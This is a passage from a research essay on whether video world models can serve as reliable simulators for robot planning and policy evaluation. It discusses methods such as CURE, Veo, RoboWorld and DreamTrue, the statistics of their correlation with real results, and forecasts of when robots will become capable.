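The first part is how much better than b the model predicts the planner will do, and the second is how much of that predicted advantage could come from model error and sparse data. The certificate passes if no action beats the planner by more than a small tolerance. A version for single decisions compares the choice only with actions the data cover reasonably well, so it provides less evidence about whether some unrecorded action would have been better.

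The experiments used a simulated ball kicked through gusts of wind, a simulated arm, and a robot pushing blocks on a table, which was both simulated and filmed. The main world model was a video generator with 28 million parameters. To control support, most training clips showed one default action, and only 25%, 5% or 0.5% showed something else. Regret is 0 for the best available action and 1 for a random one.

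On the simulated table, the 22% of decisions that passed the certificate had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. The 22% whose videos had the highest PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy, did worse than the others, with a regret of 0.49 compared with 0.26. The standard model's videos looked more realistic than those of the model CURE produced, but its regret was 3.1 times as high. The certificate also worked on CogVideoX-2B, a generator with 2 billion parameters, where regret was 0.016 for decisions that passed and 0.245 for those that didn't.

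This is strong evidence that video quality is the wrong signal for a planner, but it doesn't fully show how to decide when to trust a model. Only 37% of decisions passed with the best support and 4% with the worst, so a robot would need a fallback for most decisions. Each decision in these tests was a single action followed to its end. Plans of many steps would add the growth with horizon described above.

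### Which remedies more scale would supply

CURE is named for its steps, which are certify, upweight, rollout and explore. Upweighting gives rarely recorded actions more weight in training, and exploring collects new recordings where support is missing. The table gives average regret over four of the test settings, by the share of clips that departed from the default action.

| Method | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
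|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| More rollouts per action | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Upweighting rare actions | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 300 new clips where support was missing | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Policy kept near recorded actions (TD3+BC) | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Best pessimistic rule (ten models) | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

With more computing power, a planner can score more candidate actions and average more rollouts per action. At 5% support, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 cut the standard model's regret on the simulated table from 0.45 to 0.30. At 0.5% support, regret stayed at about 0.75 however many candidates the planner scored, and averaging more rollouts per action helped little.

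Pessimism means scoring each action by a low estimate of its outcome, such as the worst of several rollouts or the lower end of the range predicted by ten separately trained models. More compute makes it easier to train ten models. But the method depends on the models disagreeing where they are wrong, and Kim and colleagues note that generative models can be confident far from their training data. The pessimistic rules also received the 300 new clips at 0.5% support, so they should be compared with the standard model after it received the same clips. The best pessimistic rule scored 0.43 and the standard model 0.44, a negligible gain.

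*StressDream* (2026) applies pessimism more actively by steering a video model's imagined futures towards failure. It then retrains the π0.5 policy, giving demonstrations that still succeed ten times the weight of those that don't. This improved success on real tasks by discouraging risky moves that had happened to work in the recorded demonstrations. However, the method can only choose among demonstrated moves, and it can't steer towards kinds of failure the video model has never learned.

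Keeping the planner near the data is the most reliable way to stop it exploiting the model's errors, but also the most limiting. The method in the table that does this most directly did worse than the standard model at higher support, because it gave up improvements the model could have predicted correctly. Milder versions work better. Dreamer 4's penalty for straying from the data left it enough freedom to beat agents that imitated the players, and Kim and colleagues' planner favours actions that appear often in the data.

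New data helped most where support was missing. On the simulated table at 0.5% support, adding 300 clips chosen by CURE's rule reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Adding 300 more clips from the original source reduced it only to 0.38, as did collecting clips where the model was most uncertain.

Some evidence supports the view that scaling will help models generalise beyond their recordings. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of their model on video from all three of Minecraft's worlds, but with action labels for only one. In the other two, it still got 76% of the improvement in PSNR that full action labels would have brought. Unlabelled video, which is plentiful, evidently supplies part of what an action-conditioned model needs. In *World-in-World*, training on more recordings with actions also improved recognition, and the 14-billion-parameter generator was still improving at dataset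 sizes where the 1.5-billion one had begun to level off.

However, Hafner and colleagues tested familiar actions in new surroundings. A corner push that nobody makes is a new action in familiar surroundings, and unlabelled video won't contain it either. Kim and colleagues found that CURE's advantage, which was largest at low support, persisted for models of 115 million and 340 million parameters, so making the network twelve times larger didn't eliminate the problem of gaps in the recordings.

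Filling those gaps can take little data when there are few possible actions. CURE's rule calls for about 50 clips of an action nobody took when the dataset has 10,000 clips, there are 20 possible pushes and the maximum weight is 10. A robot could record 50 corner pushes in an afternoon. Recording 50 pushes of a full cup near the edge of a table would take much longer, because many would cause spills that someone has to clean up.

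## Can a video model predict how well a robot policy will do?

Video models come closest to working as simulators today when they are used to evaluate robot policies, partly because nothing in the evaluation searches for the model's mistakes. A robotics team runs a finished policy inside the model and counts the successes. This could also save a lot of work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of the robot policy OpenVLA needed 100 hours of human labour for 2,500 real trials, and that people can't reset a real table to exactly the same state each time.

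### How the test works

The test starts from a real camera image of the robot's workspace. The policy receives the image and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl," and outputs its next commands. The video model generates the frames that those commands should produce. The policy responds to those frames with new commands, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. A person or a vision-language model watches the video and decides whether the robot did the task. Repeating this over many episodes gives each policy a predicted success rate, which the team can compare with its success rate on a real robot.

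Some studies use an easier test. They record the commands that a policy gave a real robot and feed the whole sequence to the video model, so the policy never has to respond to a generated frame. The commands also contain hints about the outcome, because a policy that has missed the banana often goes back for it, while one that has grasped it moves on to the bowl. Good agreement in a replay test is therefore weaker evidence than good agreement in a closed loop, where the policy acts on the model's output.

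Researchers usually report two measures of agreement. Let x be the real success rate of each policy, y the predicted one, and x̄ and ȳ their averages. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The Pearson correlation between predicted and true success rates equals 1 when the plotted points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they show no linear trend. Any rising line counts, so a model that predicted exactly half of every true success rate would still score 1.

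The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures errors in how the model ranks policies. Each policy's violation is the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy the model ranks on the wrong side of it. MMRV is the average of these violations, and it is 0 when the ranking is right.

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 70% and 20% of real attempts, and a video model predicts 50%, 55% and 10%. The correlation is 0.97, but every prediction is at least 10 points too low, and the model swaps the two best policies, so a team that trusted it would deploy the second-best one. The swapped policies differ by 10 points in real success and the third is ranked correctly, so MMRV is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) / 3 = 0.067.

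### Three systems that ranked policies well

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a version of Veo 2 fine-tuned on robot recordings. From the robot's planned poses, the model generates the views from the robot's four cameras as one tiled picture. The researchers used it to test eight versions of a Gemini policy on a two-armed robot, with five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. Each episode lasted eight seconds, and people scored the videos. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose with the real ones but were too low.

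The team also tested whether Veo could predict the effect of unfamiliar scenes. They used an image generator to edit the opening picture, adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an object that the policy had never handled. Then they recreated the edited scenes on a real table. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that soft toys would reduce performance the least, the cloth more, and a new object the most. Across these changes, its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the real results and an MMRV of 0.06. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to move a pink brush, for example, it went for a more familiar banana. Veo was less useful for comparing five versions of the policy on new objects, because all of them did badly.

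*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller model, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, trained further on the DROID recordings. It ran eight policies in a closed loop for 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each, starting from the opening images of episodes in RoboArena, a leaderboard that ranks policies by their performance on real DROID robots in many places. The results correlated with the leaderboard at 0.989, and the two rankings correlated at 0.970. Agreement improved with more trials. The whole evaluation took 100 hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip, or about 86 seconds per rollout.

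Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4o score each rollout from 0 to 5 because a yes-or-no judge would count the video model's errors, such as a vanishing cup, as failures by the policy. GPT-4o looked for impossible events in the wrist camera's view and judged progress from the two fixed cameras. A policy got credit for whatever it had achieved before the video broke down. This is a sensible way to rank policies, but the score measures progress and isn't a success rate.

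They also changed how the model learns from its own output. Self Forcing, described earlier, weakened the model's response to actions because it pairs recorded actions with generated scenes that have already drifted from the recording. Their method instead gives the model slightly imperfect histories by removing noise from past frames in a single step, and it mixes in frames from the recordings. Without those recorded frames, the wrist-camera video's distance from real video rose from 231 to 294 on a standard measure.

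In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (October 2026), Tu, Wang and colleagues presented HF-WM, a version of the smallest released Cosmos 3 model. They trained it on about 45,000 robot recordings and 83,000 clips of human hands at work. Because recordings of failures are scarce, they also altered command sequences, for example so that the gripper opened too early, and had the model generate four videos for each. Reinforcement learning then favoured the videos that followed the commands and passed a checklist of physical rules, such as that objects don't float. Before this training, a cup in the model's videos could hang in the air after the gripper let go of it, but afterwards the cup fell.

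HF-WM then evaluated six RoboArena policies on the same 90 sessions each, with GPT-5 judging the videos. Its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and an average error of 2.4 percentage points. MMRV was only 0.002, because the one ranking error was a tie between two policies whose real results differed by a single success. This was a replay test, so it doesn't show what would happen if the policies had to act on HF-WM's frames. The same model was much less helpful for choosing actions, where close candidates and the planner's search make errors more harmful. On 90 simulated tasks, picking the best of four proposals by their predicted outcomes raised a policy's success rate from 27.8% to 30.0%.

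### Failed grasps that the model shows as successes

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse result for Ctrl-World, the open robot world model that PersistWorld later improved. The study ran four policies in six real scenes at two institutions, with 20 real trials per policy in each scene. Ctrl-World's videos were often severely distorted when the robot touched an object, which made them hard to score. Its MMRV was 0.22, meaning that the worst misranking for each policy involved a real performance gap of 22 points on average. Jain and colleagues concluded that open video models weren't yet reliable enough to evaluate policies in diverse scenes.

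Their own system, PolaRiS, uses a physics engine. A user films a scene for a few minutes, and software turns the film into Gaussian splats for the picture and a mesh for the physics. Building a new scene takes under 20 minutes of human work. PolaRiS averaged a correlation of 0.9 across the six scenes, with 0.81 in the worst. The policies first needed brief extra training on about 350 simulated demonstrations, because small differences in lighting and shadow disrupted them. The engine uses default contact settings, and the tests covered only rigid objects. A video model might one day be better at handling soft bodies and complex contact, which Jain and colleagues say are still hard for physics engines.

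Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, looked more closely at how Ctrl-World goes wrong. They ran four policies on three two-armed tasks in a physics simulator, for 240 episodes in total, and then replayed the commands in the video model. People who didn't know which model had made each video judged the outcomes. Of the 144 episodes that had failed in the simulator, Ctrl-World showed 26 as successes. Its predicted success rate y followed the true rate x along the line

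y = 0.919x + 0.087

so a policy that succeeds 10% of the time would score about 18%. At a true rate of 90% the line gives 91%, so nearly all of the exaggeration falls on weak policies.

The likely cause is a training set made up mostly of successes, which Dreamer 4's makers had guarded against. In such recordings, a gripper that closes and lifts nearly always has an object in it, so the model tends to show the object rising even if the gripper has missed it. Li and colleagues' model also did this at first. In 160 tests with altered commands, people found faulty interactions in 48% of its videos. Li and colleagues then trained a vision-language model on human labels of these faults and used its scores for reinforcement learning, much as Tu and colleagues used their checklist. The share of faulty videos fell to 6%. On the policy test, the retrained model, DreamTrue, showed 12 of the 144 failures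 as successes, and its line was close to the ideal, giving 9.4% for a policy that truly succeeds 10% of the time.

DreamTrue's average bias was under half a point because its 12 false successes and 11 false failures nearly cancelled, but it still got 23 of the 240 episodes wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the training signal may reward an outcome that looks right but isn't, because the scoring model receives only images.

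Recordings of real failures also help. *ProWorld* (2026) describes closed-loop tests on 12 pairs of policy and task. Without failure data, the fitted line gave a score of 26% to a policy with a true success rate of 10%. With failure data, it gave 19%. The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, so it is a poor measure of accuracy on absolute success rates. Ctrl-World's correlation was 0.33 on the same test, compared with about 0.8 in the PersistWorld researchers' test and 0.86 in DreamTrue's. One model's correlation can therefore depend heavily on the policies, the tasks and whether the test is closed-loop.

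Ma and colleagues likewise found that models entered in a public competition often overestimated success, while their own GigaWorld-1 came closer to the real rates. Veo underestimated success. Two kinds of mistake probably bias the estimates in opposite directions. An invented grasp turns a failure into a success, while an object that vanishes or appears from nowhere can spoil an attempt that would have succeeded. Choromanski and colleagues show an example of the second, where a new object appears while the gripper is handling another. If this explanation is right, a developer can't fix the bias by adding a constant, because the balance between the two mistakes will shift with the task and the quality of the policy.

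To find out what makes a video model a good evaluator, Ma and colleagues chained 324,000 generated segments from the competition into episodes of 20 to 30 segments. People scored each episode from 0 to 3, mainly on whether its outcome matched the real robot's. The automatic measure that agreed best with these scores (correlation 0.88) checks whether objects keep their identity. A measure of how steady the background stays had a correlation of −0.45 because, like the image-similarity scores discussed earlier, it gives frozen videos high scores. Parameter count predicted quality poorly. On an average of six quality measures, a general video model with 22 billion parameters did worse than one with 5 billion, and a 2-billion-parameter Cosmos model pretrained on robot and driving video beat both.

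Ma and colleagues conclude that following the robot's actions over long rollouts matters more than realism. Their evidence is mixed. As a group, the visual fidelity measures agreed best with the human scores, and the scoring scheme adds a point for clean video even when the outcome is wrong.

### What a correlation of 0.983 over six policies means

A correlation from a handful of policies is uncertain. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r to z = ½·ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n points. For HF-WM, r is 0.983 over six policies, so z is 2.38 with a standard error of 0.58. The approximate 95% interval for z, 1.96 standard errors either way, is 1.25 to 3.51, which converts back to correlations of 0.85 to 0.998. The table shows the same calculation for the other studies.

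| Study | Points | Who or what supplies the commands | Correlation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues, kinds of change | 4 | Policy, in a closed loop | 0.86 | −0.58 to 0.997 |
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | Recording | 0.983 | 0.85 to 0.998 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | Policy, in a closed loop | 0.989 | 0.94 to 0.998 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 | Policy, in a closed loop | 0.95 | 0.83 to 0.99 |
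| Li and colleagues, against a simulator | 24 | Recording | 0.964 | 0.92 to 0.98 |

Veo's 0.86 is weak evidence by itself, because four points can produce such a value by chance. RoboWorld has the strongest closed-loop result. All these ranges are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes independent points but many of the policies share training data.

Pooling several tasks can also produce a high correlation even if the model only captures which tasks are hard, because it will predict low success on those tasks for every policy. *Physical Canvas* (2026) reports a stricter test, computing the correlation within each task. It ran three policies on four tasks, in three batches of 20 scenes per task. The average correlation was 0.602, and it rose to 0.885 when the researchers added what they call state supervision to the model's training. The gains were large for test tubes and blocks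 and minimal for a Rubik's Cube. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) sets a good example in other ways, by giving standard errors for its correlations over 51 pairs of policy and task and by checking its automatic judge against human labels on 48 real episodes.

The choice of policies matters even more than their number. If a model's predicted success rates have random errors with a standard deviation of e points, and the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of s points, the correlation between predicted and real rates will be about s/√(s² + e²). When e is 5 and the policies range from nearly useless to good, so that s is 25, the correlation is 0.98. If the same model is tested on a set of similar policies, so that s is 4, the correlation falls to 0.62. Leaderboards tend to contain both weak and strong policies, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

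### Near-equal policies and rare failures

A developer often has to choose between two versions of the same policy. If their real success rates are 60% and 65%, and the video model's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 5 points, the model will rank the worse version higher about 24% of the time. Running more rollouts in the model won't fix this, because the errors come from the model itself. The true figure may be lower, since similar policies make similar moves and the model may misjudge both in the same direction. Choromanski and colleagues' result is the most relevant to this choice, because their eight policies were all variants of one policy model. On real robots, separating 60% from 65% at two standard errors would take about 750 trials per policy.

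Certifying safety is harder still. To show with 95% confidence that a robot drops a full cup less than once in 1,000 attempts, a team needs about 3,000 real attempts without a drop. A video model could generate 3,000 rollouts in a few days of chip time, but its mistakes would hide the policy's true failure rate. DreamTrue showed 11 of 96 successes as failures. At that rate, a policy that fails once in 1,000 attempts would appear to fail about 115 times in 1,000 rollouts, and one that fails ten times as often would appear to fail about 123 times. The difference is smaller than the random variation in either count.

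Video models are better at finding hazards than at ruling them out. Choromanski and colleagues used Gemini to help build scenes that contained something dangerous and an ambiguous instruction. Told "Quick, grab the red block!", the generated robot touched a person's hand on the way to the block. In another scene, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. A model can make many errors and still be useful for finding hazards, because a false alarm takes only one check on the real robot. But the model can't show that a policy is safe, since it may also miss a real hazard.

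### Driving

Rare failures are much harder to measure in driving. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car has fewer than one serious crash per million miles would take about 3 million miles without a crash, or 100,000 hours at 30 miles per hour. A major software change could make much of that record out of date. Companies therefore have a strong reason to test in simulation. Wayve, a self-driving company, presented its GAIA-3 world model in 2025 as a tool for safety and evaluation, and Choromanski and colleagues describe GAIA-3 as a counterpart to their own work with edited scenes.

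Driving should in some ways suit video models better than handling objects does, because a car that drives well almost never touches anything and well-understood equations describe its motion. The hard part is simulating how other people respond. If the software brakes a second later than the recorded car did, a pedestrian in a replayed scene will keep walking as recorded, though a real one might stop. A generative model can show the pedestrian reacting, but the test then depends on how accurately the model predicts human behaviour.

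A hybrid driving simulator reconstructs the street from recorded sensor data, as PolaRiS reconstructs a table, and uses equations to move the car. A generative model can then add what the recording lacks, such as a view from the next lane or a cyclist who wasn't there. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work showing that researchers can evaluate driving policies in realistic reconstructions, and suggest combining world models with physics engines for robot arms too.

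Waymo, which runs robotaxis, has published a safety approach built on showing that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. A simulator can help support such a claim only if events occur in it about as often as they do on the road. A company could check this with several past versions of its software that have each driven many real miles. It would run each version in the simulator on the same mix of roads and compare how often the car braked hard or came too close to someone, since these events are common enough to count in both places. If the rates matched, the simulator's estimates of serious crashes would be more credible, though crashes may depend on situations that neither the recordings nor the generator includes.

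## What this means for forecasts of robot capability

Robots need practice, and practice on real hardware is expensive. At the pace of the OpenVLA trials mentioned earlier, a million attempts would take 40,000 hours of labour, or about 20 years of one person's full-time work. RoboWorld's video model would need about 24,000 chip-hours for the same number, so 1,000 chips could finish in a day. If labour costs $30 an hour and a chip costs $3 an hour, the million attempts would cost $1.2 million on real robots and about $72,000 in the model. But simulated attempts are only useful if they teach a robot what real ones would, so forecasts of robot capability depend on how reliable simulators are expected to become.

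### Where each position leads

If scaling video generators is enough, compute would set how much robots can practice. One simulator would cover most tasks, so skills could improve quickly across all of them at once. Past progress in robotics would then be a poor guide to when capable robots will arrive. A better guide would be how well the generators predict contact and friction, which they still do badly. Yu Kaicheng, who directs the Westlake World Model Research Center, told 科技日报 that further scaling is bound to bring physical AI a sudden breakthrough.

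If short predictions are enough, robots can keep improving without an accurate simulator, and forecasters can extrapolate from success rates on unfamiliar tasks. In that case, robots should become capable first at tasks where mistakes can be undone. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, rated robots on 14 tasks for the research group Epoch AI and found roughly this pattern among household chores. Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom were closest to real use. Cooking had the widest gap between demonstrations and the full task, partly because a cook can't undo a timing error. Other factors could also explain the pattern, such as how much data companies have collected on each chore.

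If robots need explicit physics, they will progress domain by domain, and each domain needs its own forecast date. Navigation is already in commercial use. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass, and that what robots learn about navigation in simulation transfers better to reality. Homes would come late, mainly because it is hard to find the weight, friction and stiffness of everything in them. Scanning the rooms would be easier. A company that spent 20 minutes on each of five rooms in 100,000 homes would need about 167,000 hours of labour. At $30 an hour, that would cost $5 million, or 0.25% of revenue if each home had bought a $20,000 robot.

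If LeCun is right about abstract states, much of today's spending on video generators will contribute little to robot planning, and when robots become capable will depend on research that has yet to show results on physical tasks needing precision. LeCun also claimed in January that no company building humanoids knows how to make them smart enough to be useful, as quoted in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

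Robots might also become useful mainly through real demonstrations. Rivière and Denain report that every leading company working on the hardest tasks starts from a large pretrained model, but that the best results still require training on recordings of the specific task. In that case, simulators would affect the cost of progress more than its direction.

### Published forecasts

Few published forecasts mention learned simulators. Metaculus (2024), a platform that pools volunteers' estimates, has a question on when someone will develop a reliable, general household robot. *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, a market on the betting site Manifold, covers the same event with a 2030 deadline.

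Some Metaculus questions also list the factors that matter most. The top eight for *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video cost under $20,000?* include progress in learning from video, Chinese state support and falling prices. The top four for *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer?* include the need for millimetre precision, which delays the date, and standardised parts, which bring it forward. Neither list mentions a simulator. *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally?* (2024) listed no factors in October 2025.

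Other forecasts come from engineers, companies and researchers. 24 Канал's *Опрос SoftServe показал, когда роботы станут частью повседневной жизни* (2026) reports on a survey at the software company SoftServe. The Robot Report (2026) describes 1X's plans for its NEO humanoid. Ginanjar's *Robot Humanoid Diprediksi Lampaui Jumlah Manusia pada 2083* (2026) describes a long-range projection by American and European researchers.

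| Source | Forecast of | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 53 forecasters | Reliable, general household robot | October 2025 | August 2032 (range April 2029 to June 2038) |
| Manifold | The same, before 2030 | January 2025 | 67% |
| Manifold | The same, before 2030 | December 2025 | 49% |
| Metaculus | General-purpose robot under $20,000 that learns tasks from video, before 2030 | October 2025 | 45% |
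| Metaculus, 112 forecasters | The same | July 2026 | 74% |
| Metaculus, 19 forecasters | Robots on the market build a PC unaided | June 2026 | 13 August 2030 |
| Metaculus, 23 forecasters | Humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031 | October 2025 | 3.47 million |
| 61 SoftServe specialists, in 24 Канал | Robots a familiar part of daily life | October 2026 | 85% say at least 5 to 10 years |
| Zhang Lihua, in 科技日报 | Faster adoption of world models in driving and home robots | December 2026 | Within three to five years |
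| Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, in Newsroom America | Humanoids match human ability | January 2026 | During 2026 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, in Newsroom America | Optimus humanoid on public sale | Reported October 2026 | Possible by end of 2027 |
| 1X, in The Robot Report | First robots in US homes | January 2026 | During 2026 |
| Morgan Stanley, in Newsroom America | Number of humanoids | Reported October 2026 | Nearly 1 billion by 2050 |
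| Researchers, in Ginanjar | Humanoids outnumber people | Reported November 2026 | 2083 |

Only Zhang's forecast is about world models, and his company sells a physics engine.

The household forecasts differ somewhat. If the Metaculus range covers the middle half of the estimates, as is usual there, it implies roughly a 30% chance before 2030, while Manifold's forecast two months later was 49%. The increase from 45% to 74% for a cheap robot that learns from video is larger, but it concerns price and the ability to learn, not reliability, and many robots already cost less than $20,000.

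The sales forecast looks high against current shipments. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research count of just over 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, which suggests about 55,000 for the year. To reach 3.47 million by the end of 2030, shipments would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year for four years, and every one of those robots would have to be sold for housework. Theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the recent growth.

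Broad AI forecasts are of limited use for predicting robot capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, but defines it by non-physical work, so the forecast doesn't cover robots. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* includes a "rapid" scenario that combines cognitive and physical tasks, so its forecasts don't separate the effect of robots from that of other AI.

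Company forecasts should be discounted, though perhaps by less than sceptics discount them. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Stretching Musk's date by the same factor would put public sales of Optimus between the end of 2027 and mid-2030. However, Todd scored forecasts of AI progress in general, not robotics in particular, and Huang's prediction of human-level humanoids in 2026 has less than a month left to come true.

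### Data, touch, computing cost and time on hardware

Zhu Jun, whose company Shengshu makes video and robot models, described the training data to 科技日报 as a pyramid, with hundreds of millions of internet videos at the base and very few robot recordings at the tip. DreamZero trained on 500 hours of robot data. Companies collect much less for single skills, and their robots often fail as a result. Rivière and Denain report that the robotics company Physical Intelligence used under nine hours of recordings for most of a set of difficult chores and averaged about 52% success. Google DeepMind's shoe-lacing robot succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, and 40% of the time on a messy version after 3,000.

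The shortage of robot training data may not last. If each of the 38,000 humanoids shipped this year recorded one useful hour a day, they would collect 76 times DreamZero's training data every day. But a robot greeting visitors at a theme park records little about handling objects such as cups and drawers, so the robots' tasks matter as much as their number.

The lack of touch data is harder to fix by adding more video, because internet video contains none. If the block on the table weighs 500 grams, keeping it moving takes about 1 newton when the friction coefficient is 0.2 and 2 newtons when it is 0.4. A force sensor could distinguish the two tables as soon as the block moved, while a camera would have to record how the block slows down. Ren Guanghui, who directs AI algorithms at the robot maker AgiBot, says the industry has no standard for which senses a world model needs or how to align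 their signals, and that it can't scale up without one.

Simulators also differ greatly in how much computing they need. A physics engine can run thousands of simple walking robots at once on a single chip. Even 1,000 robots at real-time speed would give 1,000 hours of practice per chip-hour, nearly 3,000 times the 21 minutes or so from RoboWorld's model. The gap narrows when the engine also has to draw camera images or simulate cloth. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) add in *Robotic Video World Models* that preparing each object for a physics engine is expensive. Even a perfectly accurate video model would therefore be a poor choice for teaching a robot to walk, and would be most valuable for teaching it to handle laundry, food and clutter.

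Finally, someone has to check the results on real robots. By the same arithmetic as for the full cup, ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 attempts without a failure. At half an hour per load of laundry, that is 150 hours, and 20 chores of similar length would take 3,000 hours. Ten robots working 20 hours a day could finish in 15 days. A good video model could screen out weak versions first, but the final version would still need the full test. Shared tests would help, but the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reviewed 102 public benchmarks and found them fragmented. Some of the benchmarks' makers were also competing on them.

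### What faster AI research could change

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which could also speed up robotics. The best evidence on the size of the effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, sent staff to work at the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

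Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measurement, an index that Anthropic calculates from benchmark scores. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

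METR's measurement did not cover robots, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Separating the inputs to research helps in estimating what would carry over to robotics. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour and C is the computing power available for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that AI now multiplies the labour of Anthropic's researchers by 10. In Tadepalli's model, that alone would make software progress about 3.5 times (10^0.55) as fast.

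Robotics has a third input, the number of trials on real hardware, H. A simple extension of the model gives

progress ∝ (L^0.55 × C^0.45)^(1−h) × H^h

where h is the weight of physical trials. AI does nothing directly to increase H. If h is 0.5, the same tenfold increase in labour speeds up progress about 1.9 times. If an accurate simulator replaced most of the trials and h fell to 0.1, the figure would be 3.1. These values of h are only illustrations, but they show that faster AI research and better simulators reinforce each other.

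The gains should carry over almost fully to computer work, such as writing training code, building physics simulations and filtering recordings, but much less to collecting touch data or resetting a table 300 times. Companies can buy more robots, just as Tadepalli expects Anthropic to have bought more computing power for its sped-up researchers, and they have more money to do so. According to CB Insights figures in 科技日报, publicly announced funding for physical AI reached $7.38 billion in the first seven months of 2026, compared with $3.77 billion in all of 2025.

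METR's result is also a reason to be wary of forecasts of slow progress. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Five milestones to check

The probabilities in this table are the author's own judgement as of December 2026.

| Milestone | By the end of | Probability |
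|---|---|---|
| A video model gets both outcomes right in 80% of paired scenes where a small change reverses the result, with no hint in the prompt | 2028 | 40–60% |
| A video model, with policies acting on its frames, picks the better policy in at least 18 of 20 pairs whose real success rates differ by 10 points | 2028 | 35–55% |
| A robot on sale folds basic laundry unaided in 50 customers' homes, with 90% success counted by an outside group | 2028 | 30–50% |
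| A robot on the market builds a working PC from parts unaided | 2030 | 50–65% |
| A policy that practised only in a video model comes within 5 points of one trained on real attempts, across 20 unseen homes | 2029 | 25–45% |

Current models score 0% to 12% on paired scenes when given no hint, far below 80%. But AI models have often improved quickly on benchmarks once developers targeted them, and a simulator can generate as many training pairs as developers want. A pass would be strong evidence for scaling only if the model had not trained on near-copies of the test.

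Video models are closer to being reliable for choosing between policies. With the 5-point errors assumed in the earlier example, a video model would correctly rank two policies 10 points apart about 92% of the time, and would have about a 79% chance of ranking at least 18 of 20 such pairs correctly. Testing this against real trials would take around 320 hours of labour. The main doubts are whether errors are that small for policies acting on generated frames, and whether anyone will run and publish the test.

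On laundry, Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans, and one of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Companies have a strong reason to close the gap, since Rivière and Denain think that over 90% reliability on laundry and cleaning would open a large market even at about $20,000 per robot. The probability isn't higher because the robot also has to be on sale and an outside group has to count its failures. Success wouldn't settle whether video generators can become reliable simulators, since short predictions and real demonstrations could be enough to achieve it.

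Explicit physics simulation suits PC assembly because engineers can measure standard parts once and simulate them many times. Nobody had tried the full task on a robot by February 2026, but the battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs. The estimate is slightly higher than the Metaculus median implies because factories would pay for the same skill.

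The test across unseen homes most directly measures whether video models can replace real practice. The video model could learn from any robot recordings, but the policy would have to practice the tested tasks only inside the model. With 1,000 test attempts per policy, the difference in success rates would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. World Labs has already trained policies without real training data, but it used simulations that engineers built to reproduce each task. A video model that shows missed grasps as successes would train the policy to repeat them. If video models pass the tests on paired scenes and on choosing between policies by the end of 2028, the probability that they pass this one should rise to about 60%.
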